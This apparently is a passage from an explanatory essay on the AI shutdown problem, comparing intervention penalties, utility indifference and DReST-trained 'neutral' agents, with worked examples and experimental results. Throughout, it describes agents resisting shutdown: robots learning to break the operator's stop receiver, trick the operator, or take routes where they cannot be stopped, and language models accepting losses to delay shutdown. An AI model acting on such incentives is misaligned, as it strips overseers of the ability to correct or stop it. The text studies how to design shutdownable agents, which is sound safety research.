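Res-HIL's penalties are much smaller relative to its rewards. With its discount factor and seven steps per second, an arm that needs five seconds to succeed would lose more reward by taking two extra steps than it could gain by avoiding penalties. It therefore has little incentive to take extra steps to avoid the operator, but it would still benefit from any way of preventing takeovers that reduced its reward by less than the penalties it avoided.

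Pronovost and colleagues found that an engineer can create this incentive without any penalty. They trained a lander with the intervention penalty set to zero but treated each emergency stop as the end of the task. It still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed, because a stop cut off everything it could have earned afterwards. Möhn's cart-pole task had the same feature. The remedy is to end the run but update the value estimate as if the run had continued:

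−e + γ V(s′)

Here e is 1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the estimated value of continuing from the next state. If the engineer also leaves out −e, the update for that step no longer depends on whether the supervisor intervened.

### Avoiding the cause or avoiding the supervisor

A defender of penalties could reply that penalties teach the robot to avoid whatever caused the intervention, not the person who intervened. For example, an operator who stops a robot for driving too fast wants it to learn to drive more slowly. A robot that learns this causes fewer interventions and remains just as easy to stop.

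The reply is right about what the operator wants, but the penalty rewards anything that lowers the intervention rate. The intervention probability φ(s, a) depends on the state, which may include whether the receiver works. Driving slowly brings φ to zero, and so does driving fast with a broken receiver, so both are on the minimal-intervention face. The lander avoided interventions in another way, by staying away from the ground so the supervisor had no reason to act.

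RIFT's prior can protect the supervisor in these cases, but only if it includes a harmless way to avoid stops. Suppose the prior policy drives slowly 38% of the time and breaks the receiver once in a million. If both prevent stops, RIFT's policy will choose slow driving 380,000 times as often. Now suppose the operator stops nine in ten crossings at any speed, and the prior policy always crosses except for the one time in a million when it breaks the receiver. With ω at 0.001, switching to breaking the receiver lowers the objective by 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), about 0.014, while crossing lowers it by 0.9 through penalties. The robot therefore learns to break the receiver almost every time.

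The lander could not disable its supervisor, so these experiments do not test the defence directly. In earlier work from 2017, Saunders and colleagues saw an agent learn to defeat a filter they had trained to imitate a human overseer.

A penalty is therefore reasonable if the robot cannot affect the operator's ability to intervene and its own behaviour causes most of the interventions. Some stops, such as those for a fire drill or a shift change, have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour, and penalising them teaches it only to avoid the operator. An engineer could give the operator two buttons, one for mistakes and one for temporary stops, and penalise the robot only when the first is pressed. The robot would still have a reason to interfere with the first button, but not with the second.

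### Paying the agent for the stop

A designer can compensate the agent for an interruption instead of penalising the interruption. Stuart Armstrong proposed this principle, called utility indifference, in 2010. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes it, an agent that shuts down should receive the reward it would have expected if it had not shut down.

Suppose the delivery robot's expected reward for finishing its work is 10, and there is a 30% chance that the operator will stop it first. There are two branches, one in which the operator presses the button and one in which nobody does. The robot can leave the receiver alone, break it and lose 1 unit of reward, or trick the operator into pressing the button, which always works and loses no reward.

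| Payment when stopped | Leave the receiver alone | Break the receiver | Trick the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 12 |

Without a compensating reward for being stopped, the robot breaks the receiver. With a compensating reward of 10, both branches are worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by changing the probability of a press, and it won't try if doing so lowers its reward even slightly. With 12, it has an incentive to get the operator to stop it. The compensating reward therefore has to equal the agent's own estimate of the value of continuing. Pronovost and colleagues' remedy for emergency stops has the same effect, because adding γV(s′) gives the agent the estimated value of the work it could no longer do.

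*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends the idea to environments that the agent can observe only in part. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe methods for making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it, making the agent behave as if an event could never happen, and replacing one reward function with another as if the agent had not anticipated the change. They say the methods work even if nobody fully understands the implications of the agent's reward. In the example, the designer needs to know that continuing is worth 10 to the robot, but not why.

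*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* objects that a naive version of the payment can leave the agent with a reason to avoid places where someone could stop it. Suppose a back route has no radio signal and is worth 10.5. The payment makes the bay worth 10 whether or not the operator presses the button, so the robot takes the back route, where the operator can't stop it. The robot would take the back route even if nobody ever stopped it, so this is the familiar weakness that an indifferent agent won't give up any reward to remain easy to stop.

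The same paper suggests giving the agent, when the button is pressed, the reward it would expect from avoiding shutdown, which is 10.5 here. This would make the two routes equal if the operator always pressed the button. At a 30% chance of a press, the bay is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10.5 = 10.15, still less than the back route. Raising the reward for a press to 11.67 would make the routes equal, but a robot already in the bay would then earn 1.67 more by tricking the operator into pressing the button than by finishing its work, so no single value removes both incentives.

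### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent would rather deliver six parcels than four in an hour, but has no preference between an hour's work and two hours' work. When it can freely choose how long to run, it chooses at random. Thornley proves that an agent with these preferences, if it also meets certain other conditions, never gives up anything it values to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

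Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training these preferences, called DReST. The agent repeats a task many times in a row without being able to tell which repetition it is on. In repetition i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that length)

Here k is the number of available lengths, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by the best possible score keeps a long run from earning more than a short one merely because it offers more to collect. The first factor reduces the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly.

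With two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 32 repetitions, an agent that always makes the long run perfectly earns an average of 0.50. An agent that chooses a length at random each time earns 1.02. Alternating between the lengths would earn slightly more, but the agent can't because it doesn't know what it chose before.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with this reward. Their first agents collected coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality by how randomly the agents chose between lengths. With two lengths, a score of 1 means an even split and 0 means the agent always makes the same choice. In unseen grids, agents trained with PPO and A2C scored 0.75 and 0.77, about the same as a 79:21 split, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected a larger share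 of the coins available for their chosen length than the ordinary agents did, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. The ordinary agents did better in the training grids, so DReST seems to have reduced overfitting.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported near-maximum neutrality for one fine-tuned language model. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the answer options had caused part of the effect. They repeated the experiment with four larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering, and published the new results on 7 October 2026. Neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.23 or less for models without this training. On nearly every question, the trained models still chose the best work available for the shutdown time they picked.

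A separate test measured whether the models would give up some of their score to influence when they were shut down. In one example, a model has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can write a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but this takes time and lowers both scores by 2. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary reward maximiser would write the script. A neutral agent would not, because the script makes the summary worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

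DReST reduced the share of answers that accepted a loss to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. When there was little to gain from influencing shutdown, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The theory requires that the agent never accept such a loss, so this is a partial success. The models were choosing between outcomes described in a prompt, so the test does not show what they would do if someone tried to shut them down during a real task.

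### What neutrality costs

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In its example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, so it averages 1.5 coins if the short game yields one. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because that measure compares its results only with those of other policies in games of the same length. Adding coins to the longer game can make the loss arbitrarily large.

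An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths can lose any number of coins, but never more than half of what the better length offers. If the long game offers 100 coins and the short game offers one, the agent averages 50.5. With ten lengths, it could lose up to 90%. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected score would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't train for it because doing so would teach agents to prefer longer runs, and they expect such agents to resist shutdown.

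The loss is smaller if the agent cannot choose how long to run. In the legal example, refusing to write the script lowers the expected score from 5.5 to 5.1, about 7%. But a neutral agent would also refuse some sensible precautions. A warehouse robot would not give up ten minutes of deliveries to recharge if the only benefit were a longer shift. The engineer would have to make recharging part of the task or have someone else plug the robot in.

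Neutrality also does not fully protect the off switch. Suppose the shift could still end at any of the same times without the receiver that keeps catching on door frames, for example because the battery might run out. Tearing the receiver off then lets the robot deliver more parcels in a shift of any length. By Thornley's definition, a neutral agent must tear it off, as an agent with utility indifference would.
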